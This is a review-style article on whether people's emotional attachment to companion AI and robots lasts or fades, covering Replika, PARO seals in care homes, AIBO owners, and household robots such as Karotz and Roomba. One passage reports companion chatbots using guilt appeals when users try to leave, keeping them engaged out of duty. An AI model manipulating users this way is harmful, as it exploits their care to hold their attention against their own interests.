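# Does emotional attachment to companion AI persist or fade over months and years?

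## What it means for attachment to last or fade

Companion AI means robots and chatbots that people use for company or emotional support, whether or not they were sold for that purpose. Examples include robotic seals for care-home residents and Replika, an app whose users create a chatbot friend or partner and write to it, often every day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports over 660 million users for XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, and 28 million active users for Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters. Some users name their companions, confide in them and grieve when they change. Most research on these bonds covers only days or weeks, though, and a bond that seems strong at first may change considerably over several years.

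Whether the bond lasts depends on what we mean by it, because how often people use a companion, how much they like it, how attached they are to it and how much they depend on it can each change differently over time. Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot for two hours a night in her first month. A year later she writes for ten minutes, finds most of the replies predictable, and would still be miserable to lose it. Her use and enjoyment have faded, but her attachment has not. Whether she depends on it is a separate question, and one sign would be whether she can get to sleep after a bad day without those ten minutes. Two researchers could reach opposite conclusions about her and each be right about what they measured. One who had only her usage logs would conclude that the bond had faded, and one who asked how she would feel about losing the chatbot would conclude that it had lasted.

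### Robotic pets, social robots and chatbots

Robotic pets have a body but almost no conversation. PARO, a furry robotic baby seal from Japan, moves and cries in response to touch, sound and light. AIBO, Sony's robot dog, walks around and does tricks. These pets can learn a little, such as a name, but their repertoire is small, and owners have to imagine most of their personality. Social robots have a body and can also talk. They sit on a counter or roll around the house, greet people, tell jokes and give reminders. The older ones work largely from scripts, so a family can eventually see everything the robot can do. Chatbots have no body. People can use them anywhere on a phone, and those that run on large language models (systems trained on vast amounts of text) can talk about almost any subject.

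Many chatbots also store information from past conversations. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out that a person in their five-hundredth exchange with such a chatbot is dealing with a meaningfully different chatbot from the one they had at the tenth, partly because of their own earlier messages. Unlike a robotic seal, which grows familiar because it stays the same, a chatbot may grow familiar while it changes, partly to suit its user and partly because the company behind it has replaced the model.

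A result about one kind of companion can't be assumed to hold for another. In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), Onour Impram, a clinical psychologist at Marmara University in Istanbul, says that physical presence, responsiveness and flexible conversation create different conditions for a relationship. Impram gave this as the reason for treating robots, scripted chatbots and generative systems separately in a recent review.

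### Attachment and its neighbours

In everyday speech a person can be attached to a coffee mug. Psychologists mean something narrower. John Bowlby first described attachment as the bond between infants and the people who care for them, and later researchers extended the idea to adults. On this theory humans have an innate system that stress or discomfort switches on, and that drives them towards someone who seems reliable or protective. A bond of this kind has four functions:

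- Proximity maintenance is the wish to stay close. A toddler follows her father from room to room.
- A safe haven is someone to turn to in distress. A student who has just failed an exam rings his sister before he tells anyone else.
- A secure base gives a person the confidence to go out and do things. A woman takes a risky new job because she knows that her partner will be there if it goes badly.
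- Separation distress is the sadness or longing that absence brings, as when a man cannot settle while his wife is in hospital.

A secure base encourages a person to explore the world away from the attachment figure, whereas closeness, comfort and distress at parting all draw them towards it. A companion AI that soothes someone every evening but leaves them less willing to see friends would provide a safe haven but not a secure base.

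Several other things look like attachment from the outside. Companionship is friendly company, which a person can enjoy without turning to it in trouble. Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts or feelings to a machine. Someone can believe a chatbot is moody without caring whether it continues to exist. Parasocial relationships are one-sided ties to media figures, such as a fan's feelings for a singer who has never heard of them. *Loneliness to consumption intention* traces the idea to Horton and Wohl. It only partly fits chatbots, because they reply immediately and personally.

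Dependence is harder to separate out. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* distinguishes familiarity and affection, which make someone want to return to a conversation, from emotional dependence, which concerns how strongly they rely on it to manage distress and whether they keep control over their engagement. Counting minutes of use can't show this difference, because the same daily total can go with casual enjoyment, a bit of extra reassurance, or a chatbot that has become central to how a person copes.

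Addiction requires more than attachment. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) uses a common framework from research on gaming and social media, which has six features: the activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), it changes their mood, they need more of it for the same effect (tolerance), they suffer without it (withdrawal), it causes conflict in their life, and they relapse after trying to stop. Relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not enough by itself to count as addiction. Dolan's account of problematic use includes losing control of the habit, neglecting other priorities for it, or continuing despite real harm.

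Withdrawal and separation distress can look the same when an app first goes down, because in both cases the user is upset and wants it back. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a substitute would help. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) distinguishes reliance on what an AI can do from reliance on the continuity of one particular relationship. Someone who uses a chatbot to write difficult emails will be fine with another that writes them equally well, but an equally capable replacement may not help someone who has lost a particular AI partner at all.

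### Five ways a bond can change over a year

The novelty effect is the extra interest people take in something because it is new. As it wears off, interest falls steeply over the first weeks and then stays flat. That later level, which may be zero, is what matters, because it represents what the companion is worth to its owner once it is no longer new.

Habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, also produces a decline, but with a different shape. In laboratory experiments, the response tends to return after a rest or when the stimulus changes. Over a year, one would therefore expect attachment to drift down with repetition and jump after a holiday, a new voice or a new feature. On this account, a robotic pet with a few dozen movements should lose its appeal quickly. A chatbot that varies its replies and draws on earlier conversations should lose its appeal more slowly,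 although users may well tire of its manner long before it runs out of topics.

Familiarity can also increase liking. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people who saw unfamiliar words, characters and faces came to prefer the ones they had seen most often, with no reward involved. This mere-exposure effect would produce a modest early rise in liking and then a plateau, perhaps with a dip if boredom sets in. Because the effect is on liking, it gives no reason to expect that people will seek comfort from the familiar thing or miss it badly.

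In media studies, Roger Silverstone and others used the term "domestication" for the process by which a household gives a technology a place, a routine and a meaning. Some households find a regular role for the robot, such as saying good morning or playing music at dinner, and their use falls from its early peak to a low, steady level. Others never find one and put the robot in a cupboard. Average use across the two groups may not match anyone's actual use. For example, if 100 people start at an hour a day and after a year 70 have quit while 30 still spend the full hour, average use has dropped by 70 per cent although none of the remaining users has cut down. Low, steady use does not necessarily mean a weak bond, since people can be attached to a family dog without thinking about it for much of the day.

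Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson developed the distinction in research on reward and drug addiction, where craving can grow while enjoyment does not. Similarly, a user's enjoyment of a companion could fall over a year while the urge to open the app holds steady or grows. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found early signs of such a split within a month. This is the most troubling of the five patterns and the easiest to miss, because usage data alone cannot distinguish it from continued enjoyment.

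These mechanisms are not theories of attachment, which appears to form slowly among adults. Cindy Hazan and Debra Zeifman, who studied how people transfer attachment from parents to partners, found in the 1990s that partners typically served all four attachment functions only after about two years together. Nobody knows whether the same pace applies to a chatbot that is available all day and agrees with nearly everything. If it does, a four-week study would be too short to see a full attachment form, let alone fade. Once a bond exists, it may not show for long stretches while the user is content and the app works, because the attachment system responds to stress and loss.

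### Are people attached in the strict sense?

De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, says that users of AI companions show all four functions of attachment. The evidence for proximity includes interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom talked to the app every night before bed or kept it open while they worked. In a separate survey, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users who answered similar questions rated the assistant below every human relationship, which suggests that people don't give warm ratings to all conversational software. As evidence of separation distress, De Freitas cites users who mourned companions that an update had changed.

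The evidence that AI companions serve as a safe haven comes partly from experiments. Talking with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking with a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or writing a journal, mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, the relief came back each day but did not accumulate. This is what one would expect of comfort, which people need repeatedly, so repeated relief doesn't necessarily mean lasting improvement.

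As evidence that companions can act as a secure base, De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university than students without it, and a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 18 per cent of whom had used AI companions to practise social interactions. De Freitas concedes that this is the most tentative of the four claims, since the studies rarely compare the benefit with that of other kinds of support. Even "tentative" may be generous, because neither finding shows that having a companion to come back to makes people go out into the world more boldly. Practising small talk with a chatbot is rehearsal, and a student might feel closer to a university because an app gave good advice. Lakhan also calls the secure-base evidence tentative, but cites De Freitas for it, so this is not an independent judgement.

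De Freitas goes further and calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" that evoke unusually strong attachment because they combine features that other targets of attachment have only in part. In the comparison below, "yes" means that a class has the feature, whether strongly or only partly.

| Feature | Objects | Celebrities | Pets | Humans | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the person | | | yes | yes | yes |
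| Seems to understand feelings | | | | yes | yes |
| Available on demand | yes | | yes | | yes |
| Seems to have an inner life | | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Affirms the person's feelings | | | | yes | yes |
| Unlikely to judge | | | yes | | yes |
| Draws out care | | | yes | yes | yes |

De Freitas presents these as ideal types, so the table gives reasons to expect strong attachment but does not measure it. It has no column for robotic pets. By the same definitions, a robotic seal would score much like a live animal, because it responds, is always there, does not judge and invites care, but cannot tell anyone that their anger is justified. The table also has no row for consistency over time, which matters a great deal to whether attachment lasts. A chatbot that answers at three in the morning is available in De Freitas's sense, but its personality may be different next week. De Freitas discusses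 this problem separately and suggests that updates can make support feel unreliable and so produce anxious attachment, in which people seek closeness and reassurance more intensely than before. If so, a disruption could make people seek out a companion more while making the relationship worse.

Humans have a caregiving system as well as an attachment system, and a companion that seems lonely or hurt can engage it, most obviously through guilt appeals when the user tries to say goodbye. People may then stay out of a sense of duty, long after the companion has become less comforting. De Freitas derives two predictions that researchers could test. The first is that making users more attached in an experiment should make guilt appeals work better on them. The second is that feelings of responsibility for the AI should help explain why some heavy users withdraw from other people, even after researchers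 account for how attached those users are.

Impram, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their co-authors reached a more sceptical conclusion in a review for the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They examined what studies from 2010 to 2025 had measured, regardless of the labels the studies used. Dolan reports that the review included 12 original studies, ten peer-reviewed and two preprints, and that these do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers found a wide range of involvement and no single path from warm feelings to clinical disorder. In one of the 12, a survey of student Replika users, 90 per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot, but feeling supported is at most one of the four functions.

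The review has limits. It is a narrative review, so the authors interpreted the studies without pooling their results, and they describe the set of studies as non-exhaustive. The detailed logs of their original search did not survive, and they had to check every source again in a second phase, when they dropped two items and added one they had overlooked. More importantly, a review like this can establish that nobody has demonstrated a secure base, but some users may still have one.

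The two positions are closer than they sound. De Freitas draws evidence for the four functions largely from different groups of people (interviewees in one study, Reddit posters in another, students in a third). This is reasonable evidence that each function can occur with an AI companion. Impram and Szabo ask for evidence that the full bond exists, which is harder to show, and they seem to be right that no published study has shown it. There is decent evidence for separation distress and comfort-seeking, but not for the secure base.

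Researchers use the word "attachment" loosely, which makes these questions harder to settle. By Dolan's account, Mitchell and Jeon's review of research on bonds with robots, *Exploring Emotional Connections*, found that this research rarely rests on established attachment theory. One study covered in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of work on problematic AI use, merges addiction with attachment by defining addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment that people find difficult to stop. *What is Digital Attachment?* proposes a new construct, a "sustained and emotionally invested bond" with a digital entity that responds or seems to. Many users would meet that definition without having a secure base.

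The questionnaires differ too. Lakhan describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. It covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the AI. Loneliness was associated with replacing human contact but not with the overall score, so even the parts of this one scale don't all relate to loneliness in the same way. *Attachment Theory* (2025), by researchers at Waseda University, instead builds a scale around anxiety and avoidance, which describe how someone relates to an AI more than whether a bond exists. If two studies each followed people for a year and reported steady attachment, one might mean that users still felt close to their chatbot and the other that they still worried about whether it would respond.

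## Robotic pets: PARO in care homes and AIBO with its owners

Some of the longest studies of any companion AI, lasting one to five years, concern PARO, the robotic seal. The researchers tracked residents' mood, depression, attendance and friendships, but did not use an attachment questionnaire. The results are therefore better evidence on whether people kept enjoying the seal than on whether they would have missed it.

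PARO's designers made it weigh 2.7 kilograms so that holding it would feel like holding a baby or a pet. According to BBVA OpenMind's *Life Innovation with Therapeutic Robot, Paro*, the robot also reacts to touch, light and sound, has a sense of balance, keeps its body warm, moves its neck, flippers and eyelids, and behaves differently in the morning and at night. Its cries are recordings of real baby seals. In an article for the Japan Economic Foundation, PARO's developers wrote that they wanted a robot that would "inspire affection and be difficult to tire of".

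None of this requires the robot to hold a conversation. A talking robot has to understand what someone said and give a relevant answer, and its mistakes are obvious. If a woman tells PARO that her son hasn't rung, it may lift its head and cry, and she can decide what that means. It also helps that PARO is a seal, because few people know seals well enough to compare it with a real one. When the developers tested a robotic cat, people compared it with real cats and complained about how it felt and reacted.

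People do still talk to PARO. Its inventor, the engineer Takanori Shibata, surveyed visitors to exhibitions in six countries and reported the results in *人とロボットの共生と学習に関する研究* (柴田, 2004). Answers to 12 of the 13 questions were similar in every country, but visitors differed on whether they wanted to speak to the seal. Swedes and Italians, whose languages PARO did not recognise, were less keen, and Shibata concluded that speech recognition makes people want to talk. But Koreans were also keen, even though PARO did not recognise Korean.

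### Twice a week at a health facility

In August 2003 Shibata and colleagues brought three PAROs to Toyoura, a Japanese health facility with about 100 older residents. Fourteen women aged 77 to 98 joined the study. Every Wednesday and Saturday from 2 to 3 p.m., they stroked, hugged and talked to the seals while one or two caregivers helped. Other residents could also attend. The women rated their mood before and after a session on a row of seven faces, from a smile (1) to tears (7). The researchers also used the Geriatric Depression Scale, which has 15 yes-or-no questions. A score of six or more indicates depression.

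Three of the 14 had left by the end of June 2004. One dropped out within three months because she did not get on with the other participants, although she rated PARO highly. Another died, and a third moved out of the facility. None of the three seems to have left out of boredom, but the participants' average attendance fell over the year. About 15 people still came to a typical session because other residents joined in. Turnout dipped when a singer visited in November and when colds went round in January. Shibata concluded that the women had not tired of the seal. That may be right, since illness and hospital stays kept some of them away, but mild boredom could also explain the fall in attendance.

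The mood results held up better. Wada, Shibata and Tanie (2006), in *Robot Therapy at a Health Service Facility for the Aged*, reported that the residents' mood improved throughout the first year. Shibata's report includes charts for two women who, a year on, were still generally happier after a session than before it. One of them had scored in the depressed range before PARO arrived, and her scores improved and stayed better. Caregivers said that residents sat waiting for sessions to begin and that some who usually kept to their rooms came out for them. This is the study's closest evidence of proximity-seeking.

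These results count against a pure novelty effect, which would have lifted the women's mood a lot in the autumn of 2003 and very little by the following summer. They are weaker evidence about habituation, because the women spent only two hours a week with the seals and their response had days to recover between sessions. Someone who had PARO on her lap all day might have tired of it much sooner.

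A shorter study at a day centre suggests that people's behaviour can change while the benefit stays the same. Twenty-six women aged 73 to 93 had 20-minute sessions with PARO over five weeks, and 11 of them provided complete data. On average, those 11 felt livelier after every session. In the second week, how long a woman touched the seal at a time helped predict how much livelier she would feel. By the fifth week it no longer did, although nearly all of the women were touching it for longer. Shibata attributes this to touch becoming automatic after starting as a deliberate response to something new. This is plausible, but 11 people are very few for such an analysis. For example, talking to the seal appeared harmful only because of one woman, who talked to it about five times as much as the others and felt less lively afterwards in the fifth week.

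The seals stayed at Toyoura. Wada, Shibata and Tanie (2007), in *A Progress Report of 3 Years Robot Therapy*, again found better moods after three years. Wada, Shibata and Kawaguchi (2009), in *Long-term robot therapy in a health service facility for the aged*, reported the same after five, and wrote that the relationship between the residents and the robots was continuing. By then the researchers were visiting once or twice a month. The women who started in 2003 would have been between 82 and 103, and three of the 14 had gone within the first year. The five-year relationship was therefore probably in large part a series of shorter ones, as new residents replaced those who had died or moved away.

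### All day in a care house

The second project began in June 2005 in a care house, a kind of communal housing for older people. Kazuyoshi Wada and Shibata put two PAROs in a shared area and left them on for more than nine hours a day, or over 60 hours a week, compared with two hours a week at Toyoura. Residents could use the seals or ignore them. This makes the care house a much harder test of whether people tire of PARO.

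The researchers interviewed each participant using a "free pile sort", in which people typically sort cards into whatever groups make sense to them. If the cards carry neighbours' names, the piles show which neighbours the person thinks belong together. From the interviews, the researchers worked out the residents' social network and its density, the share of all possible pairs of residents who have a tie. In an early progress report, Wada and Shibata (2006) found that the network had become denser. They also measured stress hormones in urine and took the results to mean that residents' bodies were coping better with stress.

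After a year of daily contact between the residents and the seals, the researchers took the seals away and later returned to see what had happened. In *Social Effects of Robot Therapy in a Care House*, Wada and Shibata (2009) concluded that the robots had encouraged residents to talk to each other and had strengthened their ties over the year. This is encouraging, because it is the opposite of social displacement. Removing the seals was also close to an ideal test of separation distress, but the main conclusion was about the residents' bonds with one another.

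Neither project had a control group. At Toyoura, the obvious comparison would have been the same hour with the same caregivers and company, but with a stuffed toy or a switched-off PARO. Without it, it is unclear how much of the improvement in mood came from the robot and how much came from a pleasant afternoon with other people, an effect that might also last a year. In the care house, people who live together for a year may well become closer even without a robot.

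Shibata also had a stake in the result, as PARO's inventor and an author of all these reports. This doesn't make the data wrong, but it matters for judgement calls, such as which two women's charts to print and whether to report a lack of boredom when attendance was falling. Residents may also have given kinder answers because the people asking had brought them the seal. The studies show that a group of older women, most of whom were still taking part after a year, went on reporting better moods after time with PARO, but not that PARO was the cause or that the women were attached to it in the strict sense.

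### Do staff keep using PARO?

In a care home, staff have to charge PARO, clean it and bring it out, so how often it is used depends partly on how they feel about it. If it stops being used, the residents may have tired of it, or the one enthusiastic member of staff may have changed jobs.

Staff do have reasons to like PARO. Hori, Kato and colleagues (2021) lent one on and off over seven months to a housing scheme for older people. Three residents with cognitive impairment showed fewer behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia, and staff had less care work to do while the seal was there. Lending it intermittently let the researchers compare each resident with and without the seal, and a benefit that returns with the seal is harder to attribute to chance. But three people is a very small sample, and Shibata was again a co-author.

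A larger trial reached a similar result for caregivers. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* randomly assigned six group homes to sessions once or three times a week for a month. The trial had 85 participants, and residents used the seal largely on their own. On a standard questionnaire, caregiver burden fell by 3.29 points in the homes with three sessions a week (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). The difference in the severity of residents' symptoms was 1.98 points in the seal's favour, but the interval ran from a benefit of 4.10 to a slight harm of 0.15, so the trial did not establish an effect. The paper attributes this to the small sample, which may be right, but a true effect close to zero would also fit the result. Every home had PARO, so the trial cannot show how either schedule compares with having no PARO.

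These are reasons why staff might keep using PARO, but there is much less evidence that they do. *Robotic Seals as Therapeutic Tools in an Aged Care Facility*, a study of therapists' experiences in Australia, recommends training carers before a home starts using the seal and introducing it gradually. It also calls for research with caregivers who dislike the robot, since they are the most likely to leave it unused. More than two decades after the Toyoura study began, researchers are still asking whether PARO is practical in everyday care. In *Long-term care residents and staff perspectives on PARO using video-reflexive ethnography (VRE)* (Ohno, Zeid and colleagues, 2026), ten residents with dementia in a Canadian home took part in group sessions for four weeks, and ten care staff gave their views. The five years at Toyoura remain the best evidence that a facility can keep using the seal,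 but the research team was visiting throughout.

Some people never want a robotic pet. *Beyond Companionship* (2025) notes that the same device may be a welcome companion to some older people and seem childish, deceptive or irrelevant to others. Studies of people who volunteered to spend time with PARO will miss most of the second group.

### A robotic kitten and the return of novelty

Abendschein, Edwards and Edwards (2022) argue in *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction* that novelty can return after it wears off, although researchers usually treat its loss as permanent. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they gave college students in the United States a Joy for All kitten, a $65 toy that purrs, meows and kneads its paws when someone strokes its back. It has no other way of sensing people and cannot learn. After six weeks, the researchers interviewed nine of the 17 students in the wider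 project.

The students mostly described ordinary fading. They played with the kitten a lot at first and then less. One said it had never exactly become boring, but "it just kind of blended into the rest of my life again". Another kept hoping it would learn new actions, but it never did. Over the weeks, though, several students moved the kitten from a shared room to their bedroom or desk. One put it on top of a mini-fridge beside the bed, where it seemed to be standing guard. This looks like domestication, since the kitten was getting less attention but had gained a place of its own.

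Abendschein and colleagues divide novelty into three kinds. Imagined novelty comes from the gap between what people expect and what they get. Some students had hoped for something like a robot from a film and were disappointed, while others expected white plastic and were delighted by the fur. Technology novelty comes from working out what the thing is and what it can do. Relational novelty comes from other people, as when a student shows the kitten to a roommate and sees it differently because of the roommate's reaction. The technology novelty of a simple toy wears off quickly, but a new visitor can presumably provide relational novelty at any time.

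The idea might help to explain why seals in a shared lounge stay interesting for longer than the same seals would in a private room. The interviews are weak evidence for it, however, because each student spoke only once, at the end, and had to remember how the earlier weeks had felt. Showing that novelty recurs would require repeated measurements in which interest falls and then rises again. The researchers collected weekly surveys but did not analyse them for this paper. Only four of the nine students described the kitten in terms of companionship, so many of them may have had little attachment to lose.

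Cheap robotic pets may do better with people who have dementia. Abendschein and colleagues cite a six-month study of these users that concluded worries about novelty effects were largely unwarranted and simpler, cheaper robots could replace expensive ones.

### AIBO after Sony stopped repairing it

Sony launched AIBO, its robot dog, in 1999. According to *The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships*, the company designed it to express basic emotions and to pass through stages of development, as a puppy does. Unlike the seals at Toyoura, AIBO usually had an individual owner, who had paid a lot for it. TechRadar's *I've been testing Sony Aibo for 25 years* gives a price of almost $2,000 for one later model. Its reviewer, Lance Ulanoff, also remembers how upset everyone was when the dog failed to find its charger. This is a small example of the caregiving response that De Freitas describes,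 since AIBO's helplessness made people want to look after it.

Sony stopped making AIBO in 2006 and ended repairs in 2014. An AIBO's joints and battery wear out, so the end of repairs mattered more to owners than the end of production. Independent repairers, including former Sony engineers, took over the work, using parts from AIBOs that other owners had given up. *From AIBO to robosphere. Organizational interdependencies in sustainable robotics* interprets AIBO's history through the theory of self-organisation, which concerns how order can arise without central direction.

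Repairing an AIBO is in some ways better evidence of attachment than speaking affectionately about it, because repair costs money and the owner could buy a second-hand robot dog instead. An owner who pays for the repair and waits for the AIBO to come back seems to want that particular one. The evidence isn't conclusive, since hobbyists also restore old radios and motorbikes for the pleasure of getting them to work.

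*The imaginary nature of human-AI relationships* reports approximately 700 Buddhist memorial services for AIBOs between 2015 and 2018. This figure probably counts robot dogs rather than ceremonies, because temples honoured many dogs in a single ceremony. Some owners had presumably lived with their AIBO for a decade or more, far longer than any study of companion AI has lasted, and still cared enough to hold a service for it. The services may express grief, but they may also express gratitude or discomfort at throwing away something with a face, since Japanese temples and shrines hold similar services for old dolls and broken sewing needles.

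It is also hard to say how typical these owners were. Japan Today's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy aibo* puts the number of early AIBOs at more than 150,000, and seven hundred is less than half of one per cent of that. More than one owner in 200 may have been attached, because many lived outside Japan, had a dog that still worked, or would never have thought of asking a priest. But many others could have lost interest in 2001 and sold their AIBO or put it in the attic, and newspapers did not write about such owners. Researchers who recruit AIBO owners today also face this survivorship bias, since the people who still have one are mostly the people who cared. The AIBO story shows that attachment to a robotic pet can last well over ten years, but it gives almost no idea of how often it does.

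### The newer aibo and LOVOT

Sony brought the dog back in 2018 as "aibo", with a more puppy-like body and the ability to learn up to 100 faces. It cost almost $3,000 in the United States. Japan Today reports that Sony sold 20,000 in the first six months and is now, eight years after the launch, halting sales in Japan. Sony continued to repair the first AIBO for eight years after ending production.

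Some owners of the newer aibo have built a social life around it. Tech Briefs' *People, not design features, make a robot social* describes weekly meet-ups at a Tokyo café, where owners celebrate their robots' birthdays. Malte Jung of Cornell University and colleagues argue that researchers focus too much on a robot's design and too little on the community around it. The care-house results fit this view, since the seals also gave people something to talk about. These social benefits make attachment harder to measure, because an owner who has taken his aibo to the café every week for five years may be devoted to the robot or may mainly enjoy seeing his friends.

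It is hard to find year-long studies of people living with the newer aibo or with LOVOT, a warm, wheeled Japanese robot that seeks cuddles. In *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults*, older people who lived alone had a LOVOT for seven days, and some said at the end that they would miss it. One woman felt that the robot was sad to be leaving. The researchers suggest that its software may have picked up on her sadness, but she may have read the feeling into it. Missing a robot after a week is at most an early sign of separation distress, and it comes while the robot is still new. Still, a week is long by the field's standards. In *Long-term interactions with social robots*, Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues reviewed 120 "long-term" studies from 2003 to 2023. To qualify, a study only needed the same people to interact with a robot for more than three sessions across three consecutive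 days.

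## Social robots in homes for six to eighteen months

For *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk put a talking robot in 70 Dutch homes for up to six months and collected data at six points, using questionnaires and interviews. The robot, Karotz, was a 30-centimetre-tall rabbit with movable ears and a light in its belly. It read out the news and weather, played the radio and gave reminders. The researchers also had it speak random phrases to make it seem more alive. It didn't speak Dutch, so people needed some English or German to talk to it.

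Opinions of Karotz fell at first and rose again after longer use. A pure novelty effect would explain the fall but not the recovery, which De Graaf and colleagues say fits the mere-exposure effect. But people were also leaving the study, which can raise the average even if nobody changes their mind. If five households rate a robot 6 out of 7 and five rate it 2, the average is 4. If four of the households that gave it a 2 then quit, the average rises to 5.3.

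### Who stayed with Karotz

The interviews show how many people left. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2018), in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, started with one person from each of 21 households and carried out 97 interviews, timed to match six phases they expected people to go through.

| Phase | Time of interview | People interviewed | What people talked about most |
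|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 2 weeks before | 21 | What having a robot would be like |
| Encounter | Day of arrival | 21 | What it might be useful for |
| Adoption | 2 weeks after | 18 | Trying out its functions |
| Adaptation | 1 month after | 17 | Trying out more functions and getting used to it |
| Integration | 2 months after | 13 | Being used to it |
| Identification | 6 months after | 7 | Being used to it |

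Three interviewees had dropped out within two weeks, one more by the end of the first month, another four by two months and another six by six months. Dropping out of the interviews doesn't necessarily mean someone stopped using the robot, but de Graaf and colleagues say that some participants did stop, and blame the gap between what people had expected and what they got. Two-thirds of the interviewees did not finish the study, even though participants who completed both the questionnaires and the interviews could keep their Karotz robot.

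People's reasons for giving up on a robot seem to change with time. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017), in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over in the short term, and useful to keep them in the longer term. Karotz had problems with both. One woman could not get it to read her the weather forecast on the first day. A student who was still taking part at six months said it was more like a toy and had become boring.

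The six phases partly reflect the study's design. De Graaf and colleagues drew them from earlier research, fixed the dates in advance and adapted some of their questions to each phase, so it is not surprising that people talked about their expectations before the robot came. The results that did not fit the plan are more informative. After two months the novelty had worn off, but most people still had no settled routine with the robot. De Graaf and colleagues concluded that losing novelty and forming a habit are separate processes. A household can therefore go through a period when the robot is no longer exciting but is not yet part of the daily routine, and this may be when it is easiest to give up. Six of the 13 people interviewed at two months did not take part in the last interview.

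Mere exposure can't explain the whole curve, since familiarity should raise liking from the start, and opinions of Karotz fell first. Disappointed expectations explain the fall better. As for the later rise, de Graaf and colleagues say that the people they interviewed at two months were more positive about the robot's benefits once the "rejecters" had left. Those who remained had also spent weeks changing settings and choosing programs, so some may have liked the robot more because it suited them better. Only the ratings of households that stayed to the end could show whether familiarity also contributed.

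The growth in attachment cannot be explained by participants leaving the study alone. The researchers sorted what people said into 1,663 coded experiences. Emotional attachment made up 2 per cent of these at two months (about seven mentions among 13 people) and 8 per cent at six months (about 16 mentions among seven people). Even if the seven who stayed had made all the earlier mentions, they talked about attachment more than twice as often by the end. Most of them expected to miss the robot if it were taken away. One young woman compared it to a pet and called it part of the family.

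The growth in attachment calls for caution because the interviewer seems to have raised the prospect of taking the robot away, which would prompt people to talk about missing it. The published percentages also contain an error, since the column for all six interviews puts attachment at 0 per cent. Still, the growth fits *Living with robots*, a 2015 doctoral thesis in which de Graaf found that people tended to deny they could ever have a relationship with a robot, but some acknowledged one after living with it. The seven who stayed also valued Karotz's company more than its usefulness, which surprised the researchers.

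De Graaf and van Dijk's employer, the University of Twente, partly funded the interview study, and the team used a commercial robot rather than one of their own. So they were freer than PARO's inventor to report that people had lost interest.

### A robot with a job

People buy a Roomba to vacuum, not for company. It is a useful comparison with Karotz because no other device in most homes could vacuum by itself, whereas a phone could already give the weather forecast. For *Robots in the Wild*, Sung, Christensen and Grinter (2009) gave Roombas to 30 households around Atlanta that had never owned a robotic appliance. They visited each home a week before the robot came, on the day it arrived, and again after two weeks, two months and six months. Only one household dropped out, after the fourth visit, so the researchers kept interviewing people who had lost interest, and dropouts can't explain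 much of what they found. The manufacturer, iRobot, donated the robots, and the households kept them.

People treated the vacuum cleaner as a social being almost at once. *Domestic Robot Ecology* (Sung, Grinter and Christensen, 2010) reports that average ratings of emotional attachment rose from 3.92 to 4.42 out of seven after the first run of about 15 minutes. Nobody forms an attachment in the strict sense that quickly, so the rating probably captured amusement or warmth. Within two weeks, 13 households had named the robot and 19 had talked to it.

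Most of the early interest in the robot faded. At six months, 12 households still talked to it. Most had watched it for fun in the first two weeks, but hardly any still did at the final visit. Children who had been excited to switch it on had stopped by the second month.

Cleaning lasted longer than play, and households' use of the robot changed much less between two and six months than it had in the early weeks. Many people gave it a smaller job than they had first imagined. Before it arrived, every household planned to run it through the whole home, but one family that had planned to use it on all three floors ended up using it mainly in the living room and kitchen. They kept it under a table by the front door, where they would see it on the way out. Another participant said she no longer kept track of how she used it, any more than she did with her fridge or microwave. This is a clear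 example of domestication, since the robot had a place and a routine even though much of the play and conversation around it had gone.

The Roomba had a practical purpose, but some households still stopped using it. One man stopped after a few runs because he had to clear the floor first. After two weeks, another household had done ten of the 11 activities on the researchers' checklist, including cleaning, but by the end of the study it was doing none of them.

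One woman renamed her Roomba from Andreas to Ricky the day after it came and sent the researchers news stories about robots. When Ricky broke down, the researchers asked her to try fixing it herself because they wanted to see how people coped. She replied angrily that they must have programmed it to fail. She had been fond of the robot early on and liked how well it cleaned, but she gave up on it after five months because it kept breaking down.

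Affection may still have helped in other homes. Sung and colleagues found that people who kept responding emotionally to the robot were likely to put more effort into maintaining it. It is hard to know whether the affection or the maintenance came first, because a robot that works well is also easier to be fond of.

### Guilt about an unused robot

Several people in the Roomba study felt guilty about neglecting the robot. One household had run it only a couple of times in two months, and when the researchers asked why, the household members talked about how often they should have used it.

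Guilt also came up among older people who hosted social robots at home for one to 12 months. In *Mixed-Method Long-Term Robot Usage*, Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park (2022) combined the robots' usage logs with what the hosts told them. They list guilt among the factors that affected use, along with the robot's proactivity, movement and persona, and whether it met expectations. Combining the two sources is useful because a week without use might mean boredom, a holiday or a stay in hospital. However, the interview took place about a month after the robot arrived, so the hosts could not explain later changes in their use.

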